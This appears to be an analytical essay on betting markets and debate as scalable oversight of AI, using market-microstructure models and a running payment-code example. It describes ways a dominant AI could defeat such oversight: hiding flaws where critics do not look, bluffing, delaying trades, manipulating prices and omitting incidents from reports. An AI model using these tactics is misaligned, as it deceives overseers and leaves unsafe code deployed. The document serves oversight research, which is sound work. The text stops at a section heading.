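# Betting and debate as oversight of AI when one participant is far richer or more capable

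## Supervising AI by betting and debate, and the ways participants can be unequal

Scalable oversight means supervising an AI system on tasks its supervisor cannot check unaided. Developers commonly train models by asking people which outputs are good, but this works only as long as people can tell. For example, a company's AI might write 200,000 lines of new code for a payment system. The company has to decide whether the code is safe to deploy, even if nobody on staff has the time or skill to read all of it.

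Some proposals have other models do part of the checking by competing. The models bet on whether the code will fail, or argue about it before a judge (the person or weaker model whose verdict decides a debate or settles a bet), and the rules reward whichever model turns out to be right. This is attractive because recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it. An engineer who would never have spotted a missing permission check on line 88,412 may see the problem at once when a rival model points to it.

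Betting and debate both rely on rivalry, which works best between near equals. The dominant participant is the trader or debater with far more money, information, computing power or persuasive skill than the others. The honest side is made up of those who report or argue for what they believe is true. Whether a contest still leads to the truth when the two are badly mismatched depends on the kind of contest and the kind of mismatch.

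### Markets, scoring rules and debates

A prediction market sells contracts on an event. For the payment code, a contract might pay one dollar if a serious security flaw is discovered within ninety days of release, and nothing otherwise. A price of 20 cents corresponds to a 20 percent chance of a flaw. A trader who has noticed something worrying and thinks the chance is 30 percent expects to make ten cents on every contract bought at that price. Buying pushes the price up, so the supervisor can see the trader's private worry reflected in the price. How far the price moves depends on how the market handles trades. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) says that the largest exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, match traders' buy and sell orders in an order book, while the classical theory assumes an automated market maker, a program that always quotes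 a price and shifts it by formula after each trade. Both kinds of market need a settlement, the process that decides which bets pay.

A proper scoring rule works with a single forecaster and needs no market. It is a payment for forecasts that is highest in expectation when the forecaster reports its true belief. The best-known example, the Brier score, is a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the flaw appears and 0 if it does not. Suppose a model believes the payment code has a 20 percent chance of failing. If it reports 20 percent, its expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If it reports 5 percent, the expected penalty rises to 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.1825. If the penalty were the plain gap instead of its square, the same model would do best by reporting zero. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability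 that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is also proper. A common automated market maker, the logarithmic market scoring rule, pays each trader for the change they make to that score.

A debate can be judged without waiting for the ninety days to pass. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) set out a format in which two models take turns making short statements and a human judge picks the winner. For example, one model says the payment code is safe. Its opponent, the critic, replies that the refund function skips a permission check. The first model answers that the check happens earlier, in the login module, and the critic asks for the line. Each exchange narrows the dispute until the judge can settle it by reading a few lines of code. OpenAI compared the arrangement to expert witnesses before a jury.

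The first experiment in *AI safety via debate* used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. Two debaters saw the whole picture and took turns revealing those pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time with six random pixels and 88.9 percent of the time with pixels from the debate. In a harder version with four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 percent. The debaters had much more information than the judge, but neither had more than the other.

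### What staying truthful requires

A contest stays truthful if honesty is a best reply and the final price or verdict is right. Honesty is a best reply when no participant gains by misreporting or by arguing for what it believes is false. Either condition can fail without the other. If ten honest models all miss the same flaw, they will produce a wrong price that implies high confidence. The price may still be right when one trader lies, if the others recognize the lie and bet against it.

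In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. A dominant strategy is best whatever the others do (the term is unrelated to the dominant participant). Honesty is a dominant strategy for a lone forecaster who is paid under a proper scoring rule and has no other interest in the answer, since no rival's conduct affects the payment. Honesty is less secure in debate, where pointing out the real flaw wins only if the opponent's best answer fails to convince the judge. An equilibrium also assumes ideal players, whereas a real debater may have a winning argument available and never find it. OpenAI conceded that it had no theoretical guarantee that models trained against each other would reach optimal play.

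The order of moves can also matter. A Stackelberg equilibrium describes a game in which one side, the leader, commits first and the other sees that commitment before replying, so the leader chooses with the reply in mind. If the company announces which tenth of the payment code its critic will inspect before the model hands over the code, the model can hide a flaw in the other nine tenths. The model can't do this if it must hand over the code before the critic chooses where to look, though the critic still has to find the flaw.

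### Five inequalities

One participant can be more powerful than another in at least five ways, and different advantages damage different contests.

Capital, the money a participant can bet, matters in markets because a rich trader can place more orders than the others can absorb. It hardly matters in a debate, where nobody can buy extra turns. Traders on today's exchanges are already unequal. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) argues that most users compete against professional traders and often lose more than they would in traditional gambling. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* covers an analysis in which more than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the 2026 elections. These losses don't make prices wrong, since moving money from people who know less to people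 who know more is part of how a market is meant to work. A large bankroll becomes a problem when its owner wants something other than trading profit.

Private information is less of a threat to a market than it looks, because an insider who trades for profit moves the price towards what the insider knows. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes trades that made military secrets public, which they could do only if they carried real information. Such trades may be disastrous for the army concerned, but they don't make the price inaccurate. Private information is a greater threat to debate. The model that wrote the payment code can claim that a module passed its tests last week, and the critic and the judge may both lack the records to check.

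Computing power is the amount of search and reasoning a participant can do. In a market, having more of it mostly gives a participant better information. In a debate, it can decide the outcome directly, because a flaw that took one line to plant may take an enormous search to find, and a critic that cannot do that search cannot identify the flaw.

Persuasive skill is the ability to make a judge believe things whether or not they are true. It is the obvious danger in debate and in any bet that a judge settles, but it does not help in a market that settles on a public fact. OpenAI listed this danger among the limits of its debate proposal, saying that people may not be clever enough to judge even the simplest disputed fact, or may believe whatever they want to believe.

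A participant with power over the event or the judge can undermine any of these mechanisms, because each one treats whatever settles it as the truth. A model that writes the payment system's incident reports can make the code count as "safe" by leaving incidents out. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, mentions people who threatened journalists into covering up information that would have lost them a bet. He thinks such cases are rare, and worries more about traders who exploit differences between a contract's wording and its common-sense meaning.

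### How unequal the participants already were in 2026

Since 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus has matched a team of its professional forecasters against a team of the best AI bots on the same questions. It scores the teams head to head, with zero meaning parity. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team scored -11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024, -20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, -1.25 in spring 2026 and -0.26 in summer 2026. The last two scores are statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935 for the summer, and a 95 percent interval from -4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions for the spring). The professionals did better on 64 percent of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

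A second comparison supports the same conclusion, though with weaker evidence. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecaster median on questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human figures date from a single round in 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone. This is a fair criticism of ForecastBench, and the institute acknowledges the age of its baseline. The criticism does not apply to the Metaculus result, because the people there are answering this season's questions.

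Good Judgment also suspected copying, which is the more serious complaint for oversight. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. A bot that repeats the market price adds no information, so a market made up entirely of such bots would have no source of information about the payment code.

Most models struggle to forecast better than market prices. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the average forecast of a group of language models had roughly twice the market's Brier score (lower is better), even after adjusting for the market's advantage of continuous updating. Stronger models do better individually. Gu and colleagues compared 94,453 forecasts from 18 frontier models with market prices at the time, and three models (versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) beat the market by a statistically significant margin. Human forecasters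 can also beat the market. In *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), Good Judgment scored its own forecasters at 0.086 and Polymarket's prices at 0.101 over 16 races, with Alaska still undecided.

Making money by trading is a separate skill from forecasting. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) separates forecast quality from returns, and finds the evidence from trading less favourable to AI. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi between January and March. All six lost money, between 16.0 and 30.8 percent of the stake. On Polymarket the same models lost 1.1 percent on average. The amount of research a model did was not correlated with its performance, so extra computing effort gave no visible trading advantage in this experiment. The models were of the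 GPT-5.2 generation, older than the three that beat the market.

Gu and colleagues explain the disconnect with a formula. For a trader who sizes bets to match a proper scoring rule,

expected profit = score gap + disagreement − liquidity loss.

The score gap is how much better the trader's forecast scores than the market price does. Disagreement is the distance between the forecast and the price, and liquidity loss is the money the trader loses by moving the price against itself. Suppose the contract on the payment code trades at 50 cents, the true chance of a flaw is 60 percent, and a trader believes it is 90 percent. The trader's forecast is further from the truth than the price is, but buying is still profitable on average because each contract costs 50 cents and is worth 60 on average. Under the Brier score, the matching bet is 0.8 contracts, twice the difference between forecast and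 price. The score gap is -0.08 and the disagreement term is +0.16, so the expected profit is 8 cents if the purchase does not move the price. In a simulation using real forecasts, one variant of GPT-5.5 scored worse than the market and still returned 16.8 percent. A forecaster more accurate than the market can also lose money by choosing its stakes badly, and most of the 18 models lost money.

A large bankroll is therefore imperfect evidence that its owner has been right, which matters for any scheme that gives past winners more weight. Bankrolls can also grow quickly. In a live test on Kalshi in April and May 2026, Gu and colleagues, one of whom works for the exchange, gave Gemini 3 $200 to trade, and it had $360.67 after 26 days. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return drops from 80 to 24 percent. A start-up founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into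 $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He said he could not repeat it because the AI had already made the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

Part of the advantage is speed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting firm Preseen, estimates that a language model does in half an hour research that would take de Neufville a week. A fast forecaster can bet on hundreds of markets while a person is still reading about one, so a participant with more computing power can gain more information and then more capital.

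The widest gap in these results is among the AI systems themselves. In the summer tournament, the ten best bots came within 0.26 points of the professionals, while Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored -12.08. A company that used many ordinary models to check the work of one very strong model would start with a similar mismatch.

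## A better-informed trader who only wants profit

The mismatch in a betting market is mildest when the dominant trader knows more than everyone else but has no outside stake, meaning that it gains nothing from the price apart from trading profit. Such a trader pushes the price towards the truth only as far as is profitable, and its presence changes what the other traders do.

### How much an insider reveals

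Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, calculated how far the price moves in a model with three kinds of trader. An insider knows what the contract will pay. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers see only the total of everyone's orders and set the price at the contract's expected value given that total, so they break even on average.

Suppose a contract pays one dollar for each flaw that a later audit finds in the payment code. One strong model has read all 200,000 lines and has an exact count of the flaws. Everyone else expects about 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The noise traders' combined order averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1,000 contracts.

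Let v be the true value, p₀ the starting price, Σ₀ the variance of v, and σᵤ the standard deviation of the noise orders. If the insider orders x contracts and the noise traders order u, the market makers set the price at

p = p₀ + λ(x + u).

Here λ is the price impact, the amount that each extra contract adds to the price. The insider can't see u but knows that it averages zero, so its expected profit is

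(v − p₀ − λx) · x.

A bigger order earns money on more contracts but raises the price of every contract. The most profitable order is x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), which on average moves the price halfway to the true value.

The market makers must fit λ to this behaviour. If λ is too low they lose money to the insider, and if it is too high a competitor undercuts them. Their best estimate of v is a regression on the total order, and its slope is the covariance of v with the total order divided by the variance of the total order. Writing β for 1/(2λ), this means

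λ = βΣ₀ / (β²Σ₀ + σᵤ²), which solves to λ = √Σ₀ / (2σᵤ).

In the example, λ is 10/(2 × 1,000) = 0.005, so each contract moves the price by half a cent. If the code has 60 flaws, the strong model buys 1,000 contracts, the price rises on average from 50 to 55 dollars, and the model expects to make 5,000 dollars. Its average profit over all possible numbers of flaws, ½√Σ₀σᵤ, is also 5,000 dollars. Trading halves the variance from 100 to 50, so someone who sees the new price still faces a standard deviation of about 7 flaws, although the strong model knows the exact number.

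Extra noise trading does not change how accurate the price is. If the noise traders double their orders, they hide a larger order from the insider, who doubles its own order and earns twice as much, and half the variance remains. The insider's wealth doesn't matter either, because Kyle assumes it can always afford its best order.

If trading is repeated, the insider reveals what it knows gradually. Kyle shows that as the gaps between rounds shrink to zero, the remaining variance falls linearly and reaches zero at the close. The insider's expected profit is double what it would be with a single round, or 10,000 dollars in the example. The final price is right, but a company that has to act earlier gets much less information from the price. If the market runs for ninety days and the company decides on day thirty, two thirds of the variance remains.

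Full revelation also depends on a known deadline. *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation* analyses an insider who does not know when the public announcement will come, and so has no date by which to use up their advantage. That insider may never reveal everything they know. This is worrying for oversight because flaws in deployed software tend to be discovered at unpredictable times.

A second trader with equally good information would help a great deal, because competition between the two would make the price reflect what they know sooner. But it would be hard to persuade anyone to become that second trader.

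### Why rivals withdraw

Adverse selection is the risk that the people most eager to trade with you are those who know your price is wrong. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, model a dealer who posts an ask price, at which he sells, and a bid price, at which he buys. Suppose a contract is equally likely to pay one dollar or nothing, a share α of arriving traders know the outcome, and the rest are equally likely to buy or sell. When someone buys, the chance that the contract pays becomes (1 + α)/2, so the dealer has to charge that much to break even. By the same reasoning, the bid is (1 − α)/2.

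The gap between the dealer's two prices equals α, the share of traders who are informed. When that share is 10 percent, the dealer buys at 45 cents and sells at 55. When it is 90 percent, the dealer buys at 5 cents and sells at 95, so a weaker model that puts the chance at 70 percent has no reason to trade, and its estimate doesn't affect the price.

Wide quotes also drive away ordinary traders, whose losses were paying for the informed traders' gains, and the market can shut down. In one of Glosten and Milgrom's examples, the asset is worth 1 or 11 dollars, informed traders make up 30 percent of arrivals, and the others vary in how much they want to own it. If the asset has a 20 percent chance of being worth 11 dollars, their equations give no ask price at which the dealer breaks even, so he stops selling. Once all trading stops, it tends not to resume, because the informed traders' trades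 would have revealed their information. While a market stays open, however, informed traders speed up learning. Doubling their share from 10 to 20 percent roughly doubles the gap between the bid and ask prices at any given belief about the asset's value, but cuts the time the price needs to absorb nearly all their knowledge to about a quarter.

Rivals may also stop doing research. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), consider many small traders who can each pay to learn something about an asset or simply watch the price. If the price revealed everything the informed traders had learned, nobody would pay, since watching is free. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing and research would become profitable again. The market settles in between, with a price that hides just enough to repay the cost of research. In their model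 the hidden share of what research can reveal is

(e^(2ac) − 1)/n,

where c is the cost of the research, a is the traders' aversion to risk, and n is the ratio of the variance that research can explain to the variance it can't. If ac is 0.05 and n is 1, about 11 percent stays hidden. Doubling the cost raises this to about 22 percent.

Grossman and Stiglitz find that as the informed traders' knowledge becomes perfect, the proportion of traders who pay for research falls to zero, and so does the volume of trade. They assume that no trader is big enough to move the price, so their result does not apply exactly to a dominant participant. Its rivals are probably worse off, though. A model that spends 500 dollars reading the payment code can profit only from information the price does not yet reflect, and it will often be betting against a trader that read the same code more carefully.

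If the rivals give up, the price becomes one participant's opinion. Suppose the strong model understands most of the code but misjudges the refund function. No other trader has read the code closely enough to bet against it, and the company can't tell the resulting price from one that a hundred independent auditors had agreed on.

Real markets seem to rely on particular traders more than on the crowd. In *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets*, Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2022) studied eighteen months of betting on world events. They looked for traders who pushed back whenever the price moved away from where they had last left it, as Kyle's insider would. These traders' bets made prices better at separating events that happened from events that didn't, while the remaining traders' larger bets made prices worse at it. The pattern held in four other sets of markets, on whether scientific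 experiments would replicate. But few traders behaved this way consistently. The trader who did so in the most markets did so in 64 and not in 42 others. This turnover gives human markets some protection, which they would lose if a model knew more than its rivals on every topic.

### Paying for information with a market scoring rule

The insider in Kyle's model profits from noise traders, and a market made up of AI models checking code may not have any. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) cites a classic result that rational, risk-neutral traders who start from the same beliefs won't trade with each other in an unsubsidised market, however different their information, because a buyer would take any offer to sell as a sign that the price is too high.

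The logarithmic market scoring rule, devised by the economist Robin Hanson, replaces the noise traders with a subsidy, which the company pays through a program that trades with everyone. If traders hold qᵢ contracts on each outcome i, the program computes a cost function

C(q) = b ln(Σ e^(qᵢ/b)),

and charges each trader the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of outcome i is e^(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of the same term over all outcomes, so the prices always add up to one. The liquidity parameter b sets how many contracts it takes to move the price.

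Suppose b is 100 dollars and the market price implies a 50 percent chance of a serious flaw in the payment code. A model whose estimate is 80 percent buys 139 contracts for about 92 dollars, which raises the price to 80 cents. It gains 47 dollars if the flaw appears and loses 92 if it does not. By its own estimate, its expected profit is 19 dollars. This expected profit equals b times the relative entropy between the new forecast and the old one, which measures how far apart they are and is zero only when they are equal. As with any proper scoring rule, a model that trades only once maximizes its expected profit by moving the price to its own estimate.

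If all prices start equal, the company can lose at most b ln n, where n is the number of outcomes, however much the models trade. With b = 100 and two outcomes, that is 100 × ln 2, or about 69 dollars. The program never widens its quotes or stops trading when a trader is better informed, so even a single trader has a reason to reveal what it knows.

Under the same formula, the subsidy does not pay for a second opinion. A rival that reads the code after the strong model has traded, and also arrives at 80 percent, earns nothing because it has no reason to move the price. Even the first reader covers its costs only if b is large enough. If reading the code costs 500 dollars and will move the price from 50 to either 80 or 20 percent, b has to be about 2,600, and the company risks losing about 1,800 dollars. An independent check that usually confirms the price would need a far larger subsidy,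 or payment outside the market.

Raising b also makes it harder for one trader to dominate the price. Bossaerts and colleagues report that in the markets on world events, b was 150 and each trader received 1,000 points. Moving a price from 50 to 99 percent would have cost about 587 points. The designers wanted traders to be able to move prices to match their beliefs, but a trader who wanted a false price could have moved it just as far.

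The choice of market maker affects weaker traders too. Under the scoring rule, a model that trades once loses nothing when a stronger one trades after it, because its pay depends only on the prices just before and after its own trade. In a dynamic parimutuel market, where winners share the pool of money bet, the later trade can make it lose a lot. Chen, Reeves and colleagues, in *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, worked out what a trader does in such a market if it expects a perfectly informed one to follow. A trader that thinks an event is 80 percent likely moves the price only to 64 percent, the square of its belief, and one whose belief is below about 71 percent doesn't trade.

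### When it pays to wait or bluff

A trader with several turns may earn more by hiding information, even under the scoring rule. The payments for all the traders' steps add up to the payment for moving the price directly from its first value to its last. If two models trade until the price reflects all their information, they are dividing a fixed sum, so the strong model earns most when its rival earns as little as possible.

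Honesty achieves this when the models' pieces of information are substitutes, meaning that knowing one makes the other less valuable. For example, two models might each run an imperfect test of the same code, with errors that are independent given the code's true condition. After the strong model reports its result, the rival has less to add. Chen and colleagues prove that immediate honesty is the only equilibrium in this case.

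The incentive reverses when the pieces of information are complements, meaning each is worth more when combined with the other. Suppose the flaw exists only if the refund function skips a permission check and the login module fails to make it too. Each failure has an independent 50 percent chance. The strong model has examined the login module, and the rival has examined the refund function. The strong model trades first, then the rival, then the strong model again. The price starts at 25 percent and b is 100 dollars.

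If the strong model trades honestly right away, it moves the price to 50 percent when the login check fails and to zero when it doesn't. The rival can then move the price the rest of the way, and the strong model's average profit is about 22 dollars. If the strong model stays silent, the rival reveals its half of the information first. The strong model then combines the two halves and profits from the final price move, earning about 35 dollars on average.

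Bluffing can earn even more against a trusting rival. A strong model that knows the login module is sound could act as if it were broken and push the price to 50 percent. A rival that has found the missing check in the refund function would then move the price to 100 percent, and the strong model would push it to zero, for a payment that in theory has no limit. A sensible rival would be less trusting. *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence* solves an equivalent game with two coins, in which the first trader chooses between honesty and pretending to have seen heads. With fair coins, it pretends one third of the time, and a rival that holds heads moves the price only to 75 percent.

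Gao, Zhang and Chen (*What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, 2013) solved the wider problem for traders whose signals are independent and always informative, in a market with a fixed order and number of turns. If one trader's last turn comes after a rival's, that trader reveals nothing until the rival has finished, which they call a race to delay. They also report that laboratory experiments by Jian and Sami confirmed the earlier predictions about honest and strategic trading when participants knew the order of play in advance. A faster model that can always trade last would have an advantage in such a market, and a company reading the price before the final moments would learn very little.

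Chen and colleagues propose shrinking the payments for later trades. In the login example, waiting is no longer better than trading honestly at once when the last step pays less than about 62 percent of its full amount. Traders may still bluff, but they prove that with such a discount, the price converges to the value implied by all the traders' combined information in every equilibrium of a market with unlimited turns. The company should also avoid adding subsidy partway through. If b rises during trading, a model can push the price the wrong way before the rise, at a small loss, and then collect more for correcting it.

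Even without a discount, delay need not make the final price inaccurate. In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) proves that for a broad class of contracts, called separable, the price approaches the value implied by all the traders' combined information as the close nears. This holds in every equilibrium, both in a market like Kyle's and under a market scoring rule. For contracts outside this class, the price can fail to reflect any of that information. Suppose two AI models bet on whether a system will break, which happens if exactly one of its two modules has been updated. Each module has an even chance of having been updated, and each model knows about only one of them. Each model still puts the chance of failure at 50 percent, so neither has any reason to move the price from 50, although together they know the answer.

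Ostrovsky's guarantee covers only information that the traders already have, and it can fail even then. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) found, in theory and in an experiment, that it can break down when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike that uncertainty. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, show that small changes in what traders privately know can also undo it. They then let traders buy more signals in every round. As the price of a signal falls, nearly all contracts come to combine the traders' information, and the improvement is sudden. For the company with the payment code, making investigation cheaper for weaker models may do more good than paying the strong model a larger reward.

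## A rich trader who wants the price to be wrong

A trader with an outside stake may be willing to lose money on bets. Suppose the model that wrote the payment code belongs to a supplier, who gets paid only if the company deploys the code. The supplier could spend part of its fee on bets that make the code look safe. Robin Hanson has argued since 2004 that traders like this do much less harm than people fear, and can even make prices more accurate. His argument depends on honest traders having enough money to bet against them.

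### How a manipulator can improve the price

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, add to Kyle's market a manipulator with a target price. The manipulator's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the price and the target. The other traders don't know the target, but they know its average and how much it tends to vary. Hanson and Oprea find that the average target has no effect on prices, and that more uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average.

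Both results show up in the earlier one-round market for the payment code, where everyone expects about 50 flaws, with a standard deviation of 10. An auditing model now plays the insider and knows the number of flaws, v. The supplier's model doesn't know it, and chooses its order m to maximize the expected value of

(v − p) · m − w(p − t)².

Here t is the target price and w is how strongly the supplier wants to manipulate the price. Let w be 250, so a price ten dollars away from the target is as bad for the supplier as losing 25,000 dollars. The other traders think the target is around 40, with a standard deviation of 6.

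The market makers expect a trader like this to sell. They therefore subtract its expected order, m̄, from the total before they set the price:

p = p₀ + λ(x + m + u − m̄),

where x is the auditor's order and u the noise traders'. Setting the derivative of the supplier's expected payoff to zero, and requiring that the market makers' expectation be right on average, gives

m = 2w(t̄ − p₀) + w(t − t̄)/(1 + λw),

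where t̄ is the average target. The expected order is 2w(t̄ − p₀), which comes to 5,000 contracts sold. The market makers ignore all of them, so the expected bias never reaches the price. The supplier can't simply stay out, either. If it did, the market makers would take the missing sales as a sign of extra flaws, and the price would rise from 50 to 70 on average.

The rest of the order depends on how far the target is from what people expected. Nobody else can predict this part, which has a standard deviation of 750 contracts, so it works like extra noise trading. Total noise rises from 1,000 contracts to √(1,000² + 750²) = 1,250, and λ falls from 0.005 to 0.004.

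As in Kyle's model, the auditor responds to the extra noise by trading more. Half the original variance still remains after trading, so the price is just as accurate for a given amount of research. But the auditor's expected profit rises from 5,000 to 6,250 dollars. If reading the code costs 6,000 dollars, the audit is worth doing only when the supplier is manipulating the price. Otherwise nobody audits the code, and the price stays at 50 whatever the code is like. When the audit happens, the standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty falls from 10 flaws to about 7. The supplier would prefer no audit, but its average loss of 2,250 dollars helps pay for one.

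Hanson and Oprea's 2004 draft, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, reported that a more variable target increases accuracy, but the published abstract says only that it can increase accuracy.

### One market or the average of many

The commentator Matt Yglesias objected that oil and coal companies would happily lose money in a climate prediction market if this helped them defeat clean energy laws. Hanson replied in a blog post, *Rah Price Manipulators*, that Yglesias had confused the effect of a particular trade with the effect of having manipulators in the market. A manipulator who buys more after everyone else has chosen their orders does raise the price. But the presence of manipulators makes the price more accurate when averaged over everything they might want, because other traders expect to win money from them and so do more research.

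In the example, suppose the supplier's target is 34, when the others expected 40. The supplier sells 750 more contracts than they allowed for, and the price falls by 3 dollars. If the target is 46, the price rises by 3 dollars. These errors cancel over many markets, but a company deciding whether to deploy one piece of code sees only one price and doesn't know which way the error went. The company is still better off than without an audit.

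Some errors also do more damage than others. In his chapter on foul play in *Information Markets* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2006), Hanson considers a market on terrorist attacks in which the terrorists push the price hardest before their largest attacks. The market might get better at predicting whether an attack will happen but miss the largest ones more often. A supplier would have the same motive to push hardest when it knew of a catastrophic flaw. Hanson suggests betting on something closer to what the decision depends on. Here, that would be the total damage from failures, not just whether a serious flaw turns up.

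### Which assumptions survive a dominant AI

Hanson and Oprea acknowledge that their model assumes a lot. Traders are risk-neutral and have no budget constraints or transaction costs. They make only a particular kind of random mistake, know nothing about other traders' information, and always find it worthwhile to buy some intermediate amount of research. There is a single rational manipulator with a quadratic preference, and everyone knows how strongly it wants to manipulate the price. Values and signal errors are normally distributed.

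Assuming normal distributions and no transaction costs mostly keeps the algebra manageable. The assumption that traders know the strength of the manipulator's desire matters more. Suppose everyone else believes that w is 250 when it is really 750. The supplier then sells 6,250 contracts on average instead of the expected 5,000, and the price averages 45 instead of 50. This error doesn't average out, however many markets the company runs. People can estimate fairly well what a supplier earns from a sale, but they have much less information if the manipulator is a model whose goals its own developer doesn't understand.

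One dominant AI can reasonably be described as a single manipulator, even if it runs as a thousand copies with separate accounts, provided the copies push the price toward the same target. The description is a bad one if some of those copies are also supposed to be the auditors. Manipulators with opposite aims would partly offset each other's effect on the price, but copies of one model have no reason to push it in opposite directions.

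The market model's assumption that a bigger prize always leads traders to learn a bit more fails when the manipulator is far more capable than its rivals. If the supplier's AI model has hidden a flaw that no weaker model can find, doubling the prize may add no knowledge. Weaker models that share training data may also make the same mistakes, which won't average out as random mistakes would.

Traders in a real market also have some idea of who is well informed. They know that the supplier's model wrote the code, so when it bets that the code is safe, a rival has to consider whether the bet is deceptive or based on a safeguard the rival missed. Traders who can't tell will respond to an average of the two possibilities. An insider can therefore move the price, and so can a manipulator who looks like an insider.

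The blog post *manipulating futures markets* (2004) calls Hanson's theoretical argument unconvincing because it assumes risk-neutral traders, while real traders are averse to risk. It also warns against taking comfort from clumsy manipulation attempts that failed, since an experienced manipulator would be more patient than someone who suddenly drives a price from 55 to 10. Hanson's chapter concedes that manipulation could be a problem if all traders are very risk-averse.

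Hanson writes in his chapter that other traders will absorb the noise if a few of them have enough money, or if there are enough traders with less. This is plausible when the manipulator is one company and everyone else with money to invest can trade against it. It is much less plausible in a small market of AI models, where the dominant participant may have more money than all its rivals together. In laboratory experiments, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that well-funded manipulators can destroy a market's accuracy (*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*).

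### What a false price costs

Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, we can calculate exactly what a false price costs the trader who creates it. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if the payment code runs for ninety days without a serious flaw. The true chance of this is 20 percent, and the price is correctly set at 20 cents. The supplier wants to raise it to 80 cents so that the company will deploy the code.

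If π is the true probability and q is the price the manipulator posts, the manipulator receives b ln(q/π) when the code survives and b ln((1 − q)/(1 − π)) when it doesn't. For q above π, the payment on survival is a gain and the payment on failure is a loss equal to everything the manipulator paid. Weighting the two by their true chances gives

expected loss = b [π ln(π/q) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − q))].

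The expression in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy, between the true and posted probabilities. With b at 10,000 dollars, pushing the price from 20 to 80 percent costs 10,000 × ln 4, or 13,863 dollars. The supplier gets 27,726 contracts for that money, but each is really worth 20 cents, so its expected loss is 8,318 dollars.

More extreme lies cost more, though moderate ones are cheap:

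| Posted price (true chance 20%) | Outlay | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4,700 | $1,927 |
| 80% | $13,863 | $8,318 |
| 95% | $27,726 | $19,064 |
| 99% | $43,820 | $31,857 |

If the market starts at 50 percent because nobody has done any research yet, the supplier needs only 9,163 dollars to move the price to 80 percent, and its expected loss is 6,390 dollars. None of these amounts would deter a supplier with a million-dollar contract at stake.

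Suppose the honest traders have 100,000 dollars between them and know that the true chance is 20 percent. After the supplier's first purchase, they buy contracts that pay if the code fails, which pushes the price back down to 20. This also costs 13,863 dollars, and their expected profit is 8,318 dollars. The supplier then buys again, and the honest traders push the price back again.

Each reversal ties up another 13,863 dollars until the ninety days end. The honest traders can afford seven reversals, which use up 97,041 dollars. The supplier's eighth purchase puts the price back at 80. The honest traders' last 2,959 dollars would lower it to about 60, and the supplier could undo this for about 7,000 dollars. The price then stays at 80 until settlement.

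Leaving out that last small exchange, the honest traders expect to make about 58,000 dollars, a return of 60 percent. The supplier has spent about 111,000 dollars and expects to lose more than half of it. The incentives have worked as Hanson described, because the liar expects to lose money to the people who know better, but they will receive it after the company has deployed the code.

Risk aversion makes this worse. The code has a one in five chance of surviving, and if it does, the honest traders lose everything they have bet. Suppose they pool their money and size their bets to maximize its long-run growth, a common rule among professional gamblers. They would bring the price down only to 24 percent after the supplier's first purchase, and to 29, 33 and 38 percent after the next three, because each loss would hurt more than the last.

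A larger b doesn't solve the problem. If b is 100,000 dollars, the supplier's first purchase costs 138,629 dollars, which may deter a manipulator with a limited budget. But the honest traders can no longer afford even one complete reversal, because their entire 100,000 dollars would only bring the price from 80 to 29 percent. The company's possible loss also rises tenfold.

Timing might help the honest side more. The price matters only when the company makes its decision, so the traders would do better to save their money and undo the effect of all eight purchases with a single reversal just before then. But the supplier's model can wait too, and a model that reacts faster will usually get the last trade.

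### Why lenders may not help

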